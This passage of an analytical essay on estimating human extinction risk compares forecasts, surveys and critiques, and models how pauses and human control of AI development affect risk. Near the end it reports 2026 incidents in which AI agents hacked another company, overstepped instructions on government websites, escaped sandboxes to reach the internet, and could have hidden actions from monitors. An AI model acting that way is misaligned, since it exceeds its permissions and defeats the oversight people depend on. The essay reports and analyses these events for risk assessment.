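Ord's total is almost the same as the conference's, but he put the risk from nuclear war ten times lower and the risk from AI twice as high. The people at the conference thought weapons built by molecular machines were as dangerous as AI, which few researchers would say now. Nobody has ever built such weapons, so this change in the ranking reflects changed expectations rather than events.

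Ord put the risk from all natural hazards other than disease at about 1 in 10,000 over the century, and the risk from all human-made ones at about 1 in 6, roughly 1,700 times as much. Humanity's survival record independently supports the natural figure, which is about a twelfth of the most cautious upper limit derived from that record. The human-made figure depends mostly on his judgement about AI and engineered pandemics. Nuclear war and climate change, which have far longer records, make up only about a hundredth of the total.

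In February 2024 Ord reviewed how the risks had changed since he finished the book. He thought climate risk had fallen and nuclear risk had risen, while some changes had raised pandemic and AI risk and others had lowered them. He attributed the rise in nuclear risk to the war in Ukraine, the likely end of arms limits, and a collapse in funding for work on reducing the danger after a foundation that had provided about 45% of that funding withdrew. He had kept his 2020 estimate of nuclear risk low partly because scientists knew of no mechanism by which a war with the arsenals of the time would kill everyone, and larger arsenals would weaken that reason.

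On pandemics, he weighed the speed of the covid vaccines against health agencies that performed worse than he expected. On AI, he was encouraged that language models learn from vast amounts of human writing about right and wrong, and that they aren't inherently agents, systems that pursue goals on their own. But he worried that the world's largest companies had begun to race one another. The point about agents soon became outdated. The L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* recounts that in the summer of 2026 about 700 AI agents at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, hacked into another company.

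Ord gave no new numbers because he had rounded the old ones heavily and thought none had moved very far. Doubling his nuclear figure would add only a tenth of a percentage point to a total of about 17%. Whether his total rose or fell therefore depends on pandemics and AI, where he saw no clear direction.

### A tournament and its later scoring

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the source of Clancy's figures for engineered pandemics. The institute recruited 80 experts on various risks and 89 superforecasters. They made forecasts alone, then worked in teams, and spent months trading arguments. They could win money for persuading others. A correct forecast of extinction could never be rewarded, so on the long-range questions the organisers rewarded people for predicting what the other forecasters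 would say. The organisers counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people remained.

The median expert gave a 6% chance of extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. The two groups differed more on extinction caused by AI.

| Extinction from AI by 2100 | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the group gave less than | 0.25% | Close to zero |
| Median | 3% | 0.38% |
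| A quarter gave more than | 12% | 1% |

The organisers reported that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. In a follow-up study, they traced many of the disagreements over AI to broad differences in worldview. The two groups probably did not disagree mainly because they lacked each other's information, since months of discussion should then have brought them closer together.

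The tournament also included short-run questions, and in 2025 the institute scored 38 of them. Experts and superforecasters did about equally well overall, but both had underestimated progress in AI. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Systems from two companies did so in July 2025.

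The institute found no clear link between a person's accuracy on the short-run questions and their estimate of long-run risk. Experts, the more worried group, had given higher chances both to fast progress and to disaster, but a person can be right that machines will soon solve hard mathematical problems and still be wrong about whether such machines would kill anyone.

### Surveys of AI researchers

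The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers about extreme outcomes several times since 2016. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes that year's questions as nearly identical to those of 2016 and 2022, which makes these surveys the closest thing to a repeated measurement. One question asks about the long-run effects of human-level AI. The median researcher put the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction, at 5% in all three years, though language models went from producing clumsy sentences to passing professional exams over that period.

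The pool of respondents changed between the surveys, though. According to AI Impacts, the 2022 survey had about 700 participants from two leading conferences, while the 2023 survey had 2,778 from six conferences and journals. Most invited researchers didn't reply, and those who did may have been more interested in the subject.

The wording of a question can also affect the estimates. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that the organisers randomly gave each participant one of three versions of a question on human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". One asked about any such outcome from AI, another about the next hundred years, and the third only about cases in which people fail to control advanced AI. Failures of control are only some of the ways AI could cause such an outcome, so they can't be more likely than all of those ways combined. Yet the median answer was 10% for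 failures of control and 5% for any such outcome from AI.

The average for all causes was 16.2%, much higher than the median, because a minority gave very high figures. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that between 38% and 51% of participants, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

AI Impacts collected the answers for its next survey in 2024 and published it in September 2026. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, reports that more than half of the 1,580 researchers put the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 10% or more, and that 72% wanted safety research to have higher priority. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, describes what seems to be the same survey, in which a quarter of participants gave 1% or less and a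 quarter gave 25% or more.

The median therefore seems to have doubled, from 5% to 10%, in about a year. This may exaggerate the change, because people tend to answer in round numbers. If 49% of a group says at least 10% and most of the rest say 5%, the median is 5%. If 2% of the group then moves from 5% to 10%, the median doubles, even though the other 98% gave the same answer as before. Some researchers probably did become more worried, but the doubling doesn't show that the typical researcher became twice as worried.

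An even larger difference appeared when an audience at Harvard answered an adapted version of the AI Impacts question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of about 50% before the event. The adapted question referred to "unimpeded" AI development and was asked two years after the 2023 survey, but most of the gap probably came from who chose to attend.

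### Personal estimates in autumn 2026

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused leading AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team there that works on keeping AI systems in line with human intentions, supported him and put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* compares this with earlier figures. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work behind modern AI, had estimated a 10–20% chance that AI causes extinction. Elon Musk had gone as high as 20%, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had given a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly".

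Amodei's words could describe many outcomes that people would survive. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that people use "p(doom)", the usual name for such estimates, for both literal extinction and much broader disasters. In a 2023 post, Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, gave a 22% chance that AI systems take over, a 20% chance that most people die within ten years of powerful AI arriving, and a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly damages its future in that time. A reporter could have quoted any of the three as his p(doom). In September 2026 he warned of "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026).

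News coverage can also be inconsistent about time spans. The summary at the top of the L.A. Times article says researchers see more than a 10% chance of extinction "this decade", while the article itself says "within the next decade". A 10% risk is about 1% a year if spread over ten years, but about 3% a year if it covers only the period to the end of 2029.

Some people suspect that companies exaggerate the danger to make their products seem powerful, or to encourage rules that would shut out smaller rivals. Alexander replies that most of the researchers in the AI Impacts survey were academics with no company affiliation, and that several company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. This is good evidence that these researchers and leaders are sincere, though they could still be wrong about how likely the danger is.

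People rarely publish two estimates of the same risk. The blogger Liam Robins put his p(doom) at 3.38% in 2025 and 17.42% a year later, in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* (2026). Nobody can know this probability to two decimal places, but because both estimates come from the same person, the roughly fivefold rise reflects a change in his belief rather than a change in who was asked. AI may have become more dangerous during the year, or he may have learned more about a danger that already existed.

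### Why the figures don't form a trend

| Given in | Who | Outcome | Time span | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | Rees | End of present civilisation | To 2100 | At least 50% |
| 2008 | Oxford conference | Extinction | To 2100 | 19% |
| 2020 | Ord | Existential catastrophe | 100 years | About 17% |
| 2022 | Superforecasters | Extinction | To 2100 | 1% |
| 2022 | Experts in the tournament | Extinction | To 2100 | 6% |
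| 2023 | AI researchers | Extinction or disempowerment by AI | No limit | 5% |
| 2024 | AI researchers | Extinction or disempowerment by AI | No limit | 10% or more |
| 2026 | Hubinger | Extinction | 10 years | Over 10% |

The conference's 19% over 92 years is about 0.23% a year, the superforecasters' 1% over 78 years is about 0.013% a year, and Hubinger's 10% over ten years is about 1% a year. If we treat these figures as a series, extinction became eighteen times less likely between 2008 and 2022, then eighty times more likely by 2026. Using the tournament's experts instead of its superforecasters would make the 2022 figure about six times higher, although both groups answered the same question at the same time.

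Estimates of the risk of extinction by a fixed date also shrink as the date approaches, because fewer years remain. If the yearly risk had stayed at the level implied by the conference's 19% estimate for extinction by 2100, a forecaster in 2022 should have given about 16%. A reader could mistake that drop for a decline in the yearly risk.

James Hammitt, who directs the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, says in Broad and Metz's *AI could possibly end humanity* that people tolerate familiar risks and fear new ones. If so, forecasters in 2026 may overestimate the risk from AI and underestimate the risk from nuclear weapons, which would make the danger seem to have grown more than it has.

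### Whether anyone can know such a probability

Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments shouldn't be guided by estimates of existential risk from AI. They republished it in September 2026 as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, adding that the newer estimates were no more rigorous.

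They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways. The first is to count similar past events, as car insurers do, but nothing in the past is similar enough to a takeover by superintelligent AI. The second is to calculate from a reliable theory. This works reasonably well for asteroids, because astronomers can use the many small ones they have seen to work out how often large ones arrive, and physicists can estimate the damage. Nobody has a theory like that for AI companies and governments. The third is to point to a good record of past predictions.

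Narayanan and Kapoor show that a forecaster's record on everyday predictions is little evidence of how well they predict rare disasters. In their example, two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. When the true probability is one in a million, that forecaster is wrong by a factor of 10,000. Yet judges would need around a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster would score higher under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another.

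They conclude that forecasters have no "special knowledge, evidence, or models" that would make their hunches better than anyone else's. They also suspect that the published figures are too high, because people who think AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about catastrophes are more likely to take up forecasting. They acknowledge that forecasters may also have reasons to guess too low, but set those aside because they think anyone who wants to restrict AI has the burden of proof. That may be right in a debate about government power, but estimating the risk requires considering errors in both directions, and the tournament's forecasters underestimated AI progress.

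Other critics doubt that AI researchers know enough about how people would die. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* says that most of the worried insiders know little about the fields from which they expect the disaster to come. Biology is the usual example. Eric Xing, who holds doctorates in microbiology and computer science, told Scripps News in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that a virus designed to kill everyone would more likely fail, because so many steps have to go right in the correct order. This is a good objection to a particular scenario, but someone estimating the risk of extinction by any route could accept it and lower their estimate only a little.

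The main reply is that governments must decide whether to act, and either choice implies some view of the odds. Suppose a safety measure would do as much harm as a million deaths but cut the chance of extinction by a tenth. With 8.3 billion people alive, it would save more than a million lives on average if the chance of extinction is above about 0.12%. The superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI experts' 3% differ by a factor of eight, but either would justify the measure. An estimate of 0.01% would not. A government that does nothing because it won't name a probability is still acting as if the chance were below the threshold.

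In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers is very unsure how likely extinction is, but he agreed to advise a new institute for AI safety because the stakes are so high. He writes that if mathematicians could reduce the chance by 0.1 percentage points, the expected number of lives saved would be more than eight million. The 0.1 figure is the weak point of this argument because it is as much a guess as any estimate of the risk.

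A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's original essay pointed out that uncertainty about existential risk applies to both sides of the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase this risk, but it's hard to see how they know that if nobody can estimate the risk. In *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, they see nothing wrong with weighing probabilities and losses for biological risks, where analysts warned of a severe pandemic before covid, but they reject this kind of calculation for AI's existential risk.

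I think the reply works for some decisions but not for identifying a trend. A tenfold error doesn't change a decision if all the plausible figures fall on the same side of the threshold. But a trend is a difference between two figures, and if each could be wrong by a factor of ten, the error would hide even a real fivefold rise.

### The missing estimates for earlier years

We would need estimates for the 1920s, the 1950s and the 2020s made by the same method to learn whether extinction has become more likely, and hardly anyone has tried to make them. Churchill in 1924, Russell in 1945 and von Neumann gave warnings without numbers. The specific predictions people made at the time were usually about war rather than extinction. In 1960 the novelist and scientist C. P. Snow told American scientists that some nuclear bombs would certainly go off within ten years if the arms race continued. The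 arms race did continue, but no country used a nuclear bomb in war during those years.

Ord is a partial exception. He has suggested that existential risk was about one in a hundred over the twentieth century and is one in six over the next hundred years, which implies roughly a seventeenfold rise. Both figures come from one person using one definition, which removes most of the problems above. But when he made these estimates, he knew the outcome only for the twentieth century, which humanity had survived.

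Humanity's survival record also allows a comparison with the 1920s, when almost all extinction risk was natural. Even the superforecasters, the least worried group in the tournament, gave a yearly risk of about one in 7,800, which is eleven times the most cautious ceiling on natural risk. So nearly everyone who has estimated total extinction risk in recent decades has implied that it has risen since 1926. The comparison is only as reliable as the recent figures, though, and it can't show whether the risk is higher now than in 1955 or 1983. A panel could estimate the risk for 1926, 1955, 1983 and today together, but knowing that humanity survived the first three years might bias its estimates.

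## Whether human control of AI development lowers near-term extinction risk

People who disagree widely about how likely extinction is can still agree on what would make it less likely. Many people who worry about AI want humans to keep control of its development, so that they can decide how fast it advances and stop it if necessary. They claim that this would lower the risk of extinction over the next ten to thirty years. Controlling AI development is different from controlling each AI system. For instance, governments could halt all work on more powerful AI before anyone knew how to control such a system.

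### What has to go wrong

For AI to kill everyone by a given date, people have to build a system that is capable of it. The system then has to escape their control, or somebody has to misuse it, and the disaster that follows has to leave no survivors. So

extinction risk from AI by that date = b × m × k.

Here b is the chance that people build such a system in time, m is the chance that it then escapes control or somebody misuses it, and k is the chance that this kills everyone. If b is 40%, m is 20% and k is 10%, the risk is 0.8%. These numbers are invented, but whatever the true values, halving any one of the three halves the risk if the other two stay the same.

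Limits on AI development, such as a ban or a cap on computing power, mainly reduce b. Control over a system mainly reduces m, because an obedient system doesn't escape. Control does less to prevent misuse, because an obedient system would also obey an owner who wanted to kill people. Neither limits nor control does much to reduce k, which depends on refuges, food stores, defences against disease and whether a machine can launch nuclear weapons.

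An AI takeover wouldn't necessarily kill everyone. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne imagine AI systems that seize the earth but leave people to live in something like a wildlife refuge. They focus on how humanity might survive powerful AI, and think there are four main ways.

| Survival story | What saves people | What it lowers | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | The science proves too hard | b | Progress has been fast, and millions of AIs no cleverer than people might be dangerous enough |
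| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans research into more powerful AI | b | Everyone has to agree, and each gains by carrying on |
| Alignment | AI systems have goals that don't lead them to destroy people | m | AIs and people may compete for resources and for control |
| Oversight | People detect and disable dangerous systems | m | Human overseers and shutdown switches sometimes fail |

Cappelen and colleagues treat these as four layers of safety, each needed only if the earlier ones have failed. They calculate the chance of destruction by multiplying the chances that each layer fails, given that the earlier ones did. If every layer has a 50% chance of working, the chance of destruction is 6.25%. It rises to about 66% if each layer has a 10% chance of working, and falls to one in 10,000 if each has a 90% chance. If the technical plateau has a 10% chance, a ban 20%, alignment 50% and oversight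 40%, the chance of destruction is 21.6%. Raising the chance of a ban to 60% would halve that figure.

Governments that couldn't agree on a ban might also be careless about oversight, so the layers of protection may well fail together, like the backups in Scott Sagan's study of nuclear forces.

None of these results is an estimate of near-term extinction risk. Cappelen and colleagues look a few thousand years ahead, and they count near-extinction and the loss of human autonomy as well as extinction. Looking so far ahead strengthens their case against oversight. If oversight had a 0.1% chance of failing fatally each year, destruction would be about 95% likely within 3,000 years but only 2% likely within twenty. They also doubt that a ban could last for millennia. They point out that people largely gave up airships after the Hindenburg disaster, but that was less than a century ago. For the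 near term, a ban that held for twenty or thirty years would be enough.

### Buying time and using it

Suppose people are five years from building a system that has a 10% chance of killing everyone, whenever they build it. If an international agreement delays it by twenty years, the risk from this system over the next twenty years drops from 10% to zero, but the chance that it eventually kills everyone is still 10%. If researchers use the delay to make the system half as dangerous, the eventual risk falls to 5%.

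A successful delay lowers near-term risk almost by definition, but whether it lowers total risk depends on how people use the time. They could work on alignment, find ways to verify a treaty, or build defences against engineered diseases. They could also waste it. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) warns that chips and algorithms might keep improving during a pause, making progress explosive once it ended. People would also have had no chance to get used to weaker systems first.

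Bostrom thinks the timing of a delay in AI development matters as much as its length. Researchers can study only weaker systems until a powerful one exists, but then they can probe it under restrictions and use it to help with their work. He expects safety research to progress very fast for the first weeks or months after that, fast for perhaps another year, and much more slowly from then on. If he is right, a year's pause just before companies release the system widely would do more good than a year's delay now. The later pause would also be harder to achieve, because the system would be at its most valuable and rivals might be close behind.

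He also compares a fixed delay with a policy of testing the system repeatedly and releasing it only when the results are good enough. In his model, repeated testing does better because people release safe systems sooner and hold dangerous ones back for longer. As he points out, this works only if the people in charge are willing and able to change their plans after a bad result, and in practice control of AI development means being able to do so.

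### Obedient machines in human hands

Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that people worry too much about artificial superintelligence (ASI) escaping control. ASI is AI that outperforms people at almost any mental task and can also act in the physical world. Like Flint, he thinks ASI's power is itself dangerous, whoever holds it. Physicists couldn't have discovered quantum mechanics in a form that led to modern electronics but not to nuclear weapons, and he expects a machine that understands nature deeply to uncover dangerous facts along with useful ones.

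Companies train their systems to refuse dangerous requests, but Nielsen doubts that this protection can last. Armies and some people who publish their models for anyone to use will want systems without such limits. He also expects unrestricted systems to be easier to build than well-behaved ones, because understanding the world is a clear goal, while people disagree about what a system should refuse to do.

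Nielsen also thinks that alignment work brings the danger closer. His example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give the kinds of answers that people rate highly. Researchers developed it to align AI systems, but it also made ChatGPT polite enough to sell, and ChatGPT's success helped to start a race among companies. He believes that many alignment researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have made extinction or something similarly bad more likely, though he says he desperately hopes he is wrong.

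A rough calculation shows how alignment research could give companies more control over their AI systems yet slightly increase the danger to everyone. Suppose there is a 30% chance that people build a dangerous system within twenty years. If they do, there is a 10% chance that it escapes and a 10% chance that somebody misuses it, so the chance of a disaster is about 6%. Now suppose alignment research halves the chance of escape but makes AI so profitable that the chance of building a dangerous system rises to 45%. The chance of a disaster becomes 45% × 15%, or about 6.75%.

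Alignment research may raise extinction risk by speeding up AI development, but nobody has measured how much it has done so. ChatGPT shows that well-behaved systems sell better. Without this research, though, other engineers might soon have found another way to make a chatbot polite, and the AI race would then have started at about the same time. And if dangerous systems are coming anyway, people will be safer if those systems obey somebody.

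Nielsen's objection to relying on control over AI systems strengthens the case for controlling their development, because a system that nobody has built can't escape or be misused. He wants stronger governments, laws and defensive technology outside the AI companies, though he admits he has no complete plan for how this would succeed.

Cappelen and colleagues describe another way safety work could backfire. In their story, a safety device stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Because the city survives, nobody feels the need to restrict AI. Ten years later, a more powerful system gets past the same device and destroys humanity. They suggest that some safety researchers should therefore concentrate on using accidents to bring about bans instead of on preventing accidents.

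This advice would be hard to follow. An accident has to be large to change many minds, and a large accident might kill many people without leading to a ban. Car crashes kill more than a million people a year, yet no country has banned cars. Cappelen and colleagues accept that preventing a particular accident can still be the right choice.

### What waiting costs

Delaying advanced AI also delays any benefits it could bring. Bostrom argues that building superintelligence is more like having risky heart surgery than playing Russian roulette, because a patient who refuses surgery is also in danger. About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from disease and old age, and superintelligence might find cures.

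His simplest model compares building superintelligence immediately with never building it. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left to live. With it, he assumes that everyone would permanently have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives an average of about 1,400 years left. Building it would then increase average remaining life if the chance that it immediately kills everyone is below 97%. When he adds the option of waiting for safer systems, the best delay is usually less than ten years. He favours moving quickly until the technology is ready and then pausing briefly.

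These results are about serving the interests of people alive today, which is a different goal from lowering the risk of extinction. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 620 million people would die during a ten-year delay. Those deaths count heavily in Bostrom's calculation, but they don't make extinction more likely. In a preface to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he had also planned to analyse the timing that minimises existential risk, but left it for future work.

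In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads Bostrom's paper as mostly a case for rushing towards superintelligence and finds that position abhorrent in present circumstances. His reading fairly describes the paper's advice about the years before the technology is ready, but it leaves out the pause Bostrom recommends once it is ready.

Delaying advanced AI prolongs any other extinction risks that it would have ended. Suppose that these come to 0.1% a year and that AI would end them completely. Over ten years they add up to 1 − 0.999^10, or about 1%. Suppose also that AI launched now would have a 10% chance of killing everyone, which leaves humanity a 90% chance of survival. Launching it in ten years gives a chance of about 0.99 × (1 − r), where r is the risk from AI by then. Waiting therefore gives a better chance of survival if ten years of work bring r below about 9.1%.

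That would be a modest achievement, but the answer depends heavily on the starting assumptions. The table shows how low the risk from AI must be after ten years for the delay to be worthwhile.

| Other extinction risks | AI risk now: 1% | AI risk now: 10% | AI risk now: 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% a year | 0.9% | 9.9% | 29.9% |
| 0.1% a year | 0.005% | 9.1% | 29.3% |
| 1% a year | Delay never pays | 0.5% | 22.6% |

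People who think AI is very dangerous should therefore usually want to wait, even if they expect slow progress on safety. Those who put the risk from AI at 1% and other risks at 0.1% a year should want to go ahead, because a delay would have to remove almost all of the risk from AI to be worth it.

The figure of 0.1% a year is probably too high, which makes the case for speed look stronger than it is. The biosecurity experts in Clancy's table put the risk from engineered pathogens at about a quarter of that, and nuclear war seems to add much less. Advanced AI also might not end these risks, since it could help attackers as well as defenders. On the other hand, Bostrom points out that a pause could leave the world exposed to AI systems that can help design weapons but can't protect people from them. The other risks would then be higher during a pause than they are today.

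*A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, an essay on the EA Forum, turns the same reasoning into a rule for when to stop waiting. If safety work removes a fraction s of the remaining AI risk each year, and other risks add up to λ a year, humanity has the best chance of survival if it launches the system when the AI risk has fallen to

r = λ / (λ + s).

At that point, another year of safety work would remove as much risk as another year of waiting would add. With s at 10% and λ at 0.1%, r is about 1%. Reducing AI risk from 10% to that level would take a little over twenty years.

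### Rivals and concentrated power

According to the essay, a single government or company would probably not wait that long, because it cares about its own survival as well as humanity's. Suppose a government thinks it has a 1% chance each year of being destroyed in a war, and believes superintelligence would protect it. Under the same formula, it would launch at a risk of about 9%, after waiting about a year instead of twenty.

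According to the essay, publishing a safety technique could therefore make extinction more likely if it made a system safe enough for a reckless government to launch but still too dangerous for humanity as a whole. But in the model, safety improves every year anyway, so the same government would soon reach 9% without the technique. Publishing it does harm only if somebody would have used the extra time to stop the launch or produce a much safer system.

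A more common objection is that if careful people hold back, careless ones will take the lead. President Trump made this argument in September 2026, when he said that the United States was not "putting on brakes" because it was ahead of China. Whether the argument is right depends on how large the lead is and how much worse the rival would be.

Suppose that a careful company's system would have a 5% chance of killing everyone, its rival's would have an 8% chance, and only the first system finished matters. A year's pause would let the careful company reduce its risk to 4.5%. The pause would lower the overall risk if the chance of losing the lead during that year were below about one in seven, and raise it if the chance were higher. If both companies paused together, the careful company would keep its lead and both systems could become safer, so controlling AI development usually takes coordination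 between companies.

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. This policy may be sensible for one company, given what the others are doing. But if every company follows it, none will pause when the race is close, which is when they are most tempted to cut corners.

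Agreements bring problems of their own. Bostrom lists several ways in which a pause could go wrong:

- work might continue in secret or move to less scrupulous countries;
- governments might exempt their armies, so that AI development became more secretive and more military;
- countries might accuse one another of cheating and come into conflict over it;
- enforcement might require an apparatus that pushed the world towards totalitarian rule.

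The last of these is the danger of permanent tyranny, which Bostrom's surveillance proposal also raised. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that leaders might ban more powerful AI partly to protect their own position. Control could still lower the risk of extinction despite this danger, and an unrestrained race could leave the winner with just as much power.

How intrusive enforcement would have to be depends largely on computer chips. Companies train the largest AI models on special chips that are scarce and very hard to make, so inspectors could watch chip factories and large data centres. If the danger came from a weapon that anybody could make at home, they might have to watch everyone. Bostrom warns that this may not last, because if algorithms and hardware keep improving, people might eventually be able to run dangerous AI systems on ordinary computers. Controlling AI development without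 mass surveillance may therefore be possible only for a limited time, which is another reason it matters how people use a delay.

### Whether ordinary institutions are enough

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of this calls for exceptional measures. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society over decades. Hospitals, banks and armies tend to be slow to trust new systems with dangerous tasks, and people can limit what a system may do, monitor it and shut it down if something goes wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society resilient to AI accidents than try to stop AI from spreading, partly because restrictions would concentrate it in a few hands.

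Nielsen calls a similar view the best reply to his own concerns. Institutions have usually acted late and then caught up, and he thinks this has worked well enough for thousands of inventions.

He doubts this will continue to work, because it assumes AI will improve slowly enough for institutions to keep up. Experts can be badly wrong about this. Admiral William Leahy, a former physics and chemistry teacher who became President Truman's most senior military adviser, told Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off.

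The disagreement is mostly about how soon a system capable of killing everyone could exist. If AI is a normal technology, the chance of such a system in the next few decades is close to zero. Strict limits would then deprive people of large benefits to reduce an extinction risk that was already tiny. If the chance is large, ordinary institutions may have only a few years to adapt. Testing, auditing and accident reporting are useful in either case because they help with everyday harms and show whether systems are becoming more dangerous.

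### How much control people had in 2026

The events of 2026 provide some evidence of how well people can control AI systems and the companies that build them, though not of how likely extinction is. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI afterwards paused part of its training for two weeks.

That same summer, OpenAI's agents went beyond their instructions on several US government websites, as Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. Some found developer keys that gave access to Department of Education data, though they gathered only public information. Others found public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet. Transluce, which evaluates AI systems, says agents that appeared to be OpenAI's also tried and failed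 to hack the Department of Education's website. OpenAI has not confirmed this.

In September, a research model at OpenAI used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models until 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, the company had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, moved from one system to another and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws and tightened its network restrictions before it resumed training.

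People clearly used the time in this case, but 11 days is far shorter than the delays in the arguments above. If a year of safety work removes a tenth of the danger, 11 days removes about 0.3% of it. The pause showed that a company can stop its own training for a while, but not that OpenAI could have stopped for several years while its competitors carried on, or that anyone else could have made it stop.

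Outsiders also had to take much of this on trust. OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had resumed training three weeks earlier. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a pilot review by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research groups, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the groups that it had patched all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs. By then the company had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

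These incidents suggest that research systems' chance of escaping some controls is well above zero. We can learn little about k from them, because none came close to causing mass death. Companies noticed the escapes, repaired the flaws and warned many of those affected, which is roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor would expect of ordinary institutions. A sceptic could answer that outsiders know only about the incidents that somebody noticed.

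Cappelen and colleagues expect an accident to lead to a ban only if it is large, an AI system clearly caused it, and nobody could easily have avoided it by adjusting the system. Governments' response to the 2026 incidents fits this expectation. AI agents clearly caused the incidents, but the harm was small and engineers could point to particular flaws they had repaired, so the result was a series of short pauses and no ban.

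The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic both called for AI development to slow down, but no government required it. On 29 September Trump signed an accord with six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It provides for internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Outside auditors could still help, because the public often depends on the companies' own accounts.

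The United States and China made a modest start on coordination. In September, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The two governments' announcements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, except that the White House calls the subject "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI.

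US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the US and China also expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). He stressed that they would keep competing. Shared tests could help a later agreement, since two governments can hardly agree to hold back dangerous systems if they measure danger differently.

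When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for the two countries to cooperate on keeping AI under human control. Trump said the United States opposed global rules that could stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reports that officials still had to settle the details of an incident channel. The two sides also had not resolved their dispute over American limits on advanced chip sales to China. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* says the presidents expected to meet again in Miami in December.

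The most specific result concerns weapons. Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). If both countries keep to this, an AI system that escaped control or made a mistake would be less able to start a nuclear war. But outsiders would find it very hard to check what software runs inside a military command centre. The agreement also covers only military uses of AI, so it doesn't limit how fast anyone builds more powerful systems.

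## How these claims could be tested

Waiting to see whether humanity survives won't settle these disagreements in anyone's lifetime. Suppose one person puts the yearly risk of extinction at 1% and another puts it at 0.1%. Each year of survival is about 1.009 times as likely under the lower estimate (0.999/0.99). After thirty years of survival, the evidence would favour the lower estimate by only 1.3 to 1, and reaching 20 to 1 would take about 330 years. If the yearly risk is 1%, there is a 96% chance that humanity would go extinct before then. Telling 0.1% from 0.01% by the same standard would take about 3,300 years.

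Anyone who wants an answer sooner has to measure something other than survival and decide in advance which results would count against the claim.

### Three claims that could fail

The claim about the century is that humanity was more likely to die out, from any cause, in 2026 than in 1926. The comparison should use total risk, because natural and human-made hazards interact so much that Baum sees a case for dropping the distinction. For the claim to be true, human-made hazards must add more risk than people have removed by protecting themselves against natural ones. That reduction is probably less than one in 87,000 a year. Counts of wars and famines provide little evidence either way. Research on refuges, the worst nuclear winters and whether a mirror bacterium could feed itself would cast serious doubt on the claim if it showed that every known human-made hazard would almost certainly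 leave enough survivors for humanity to continue.

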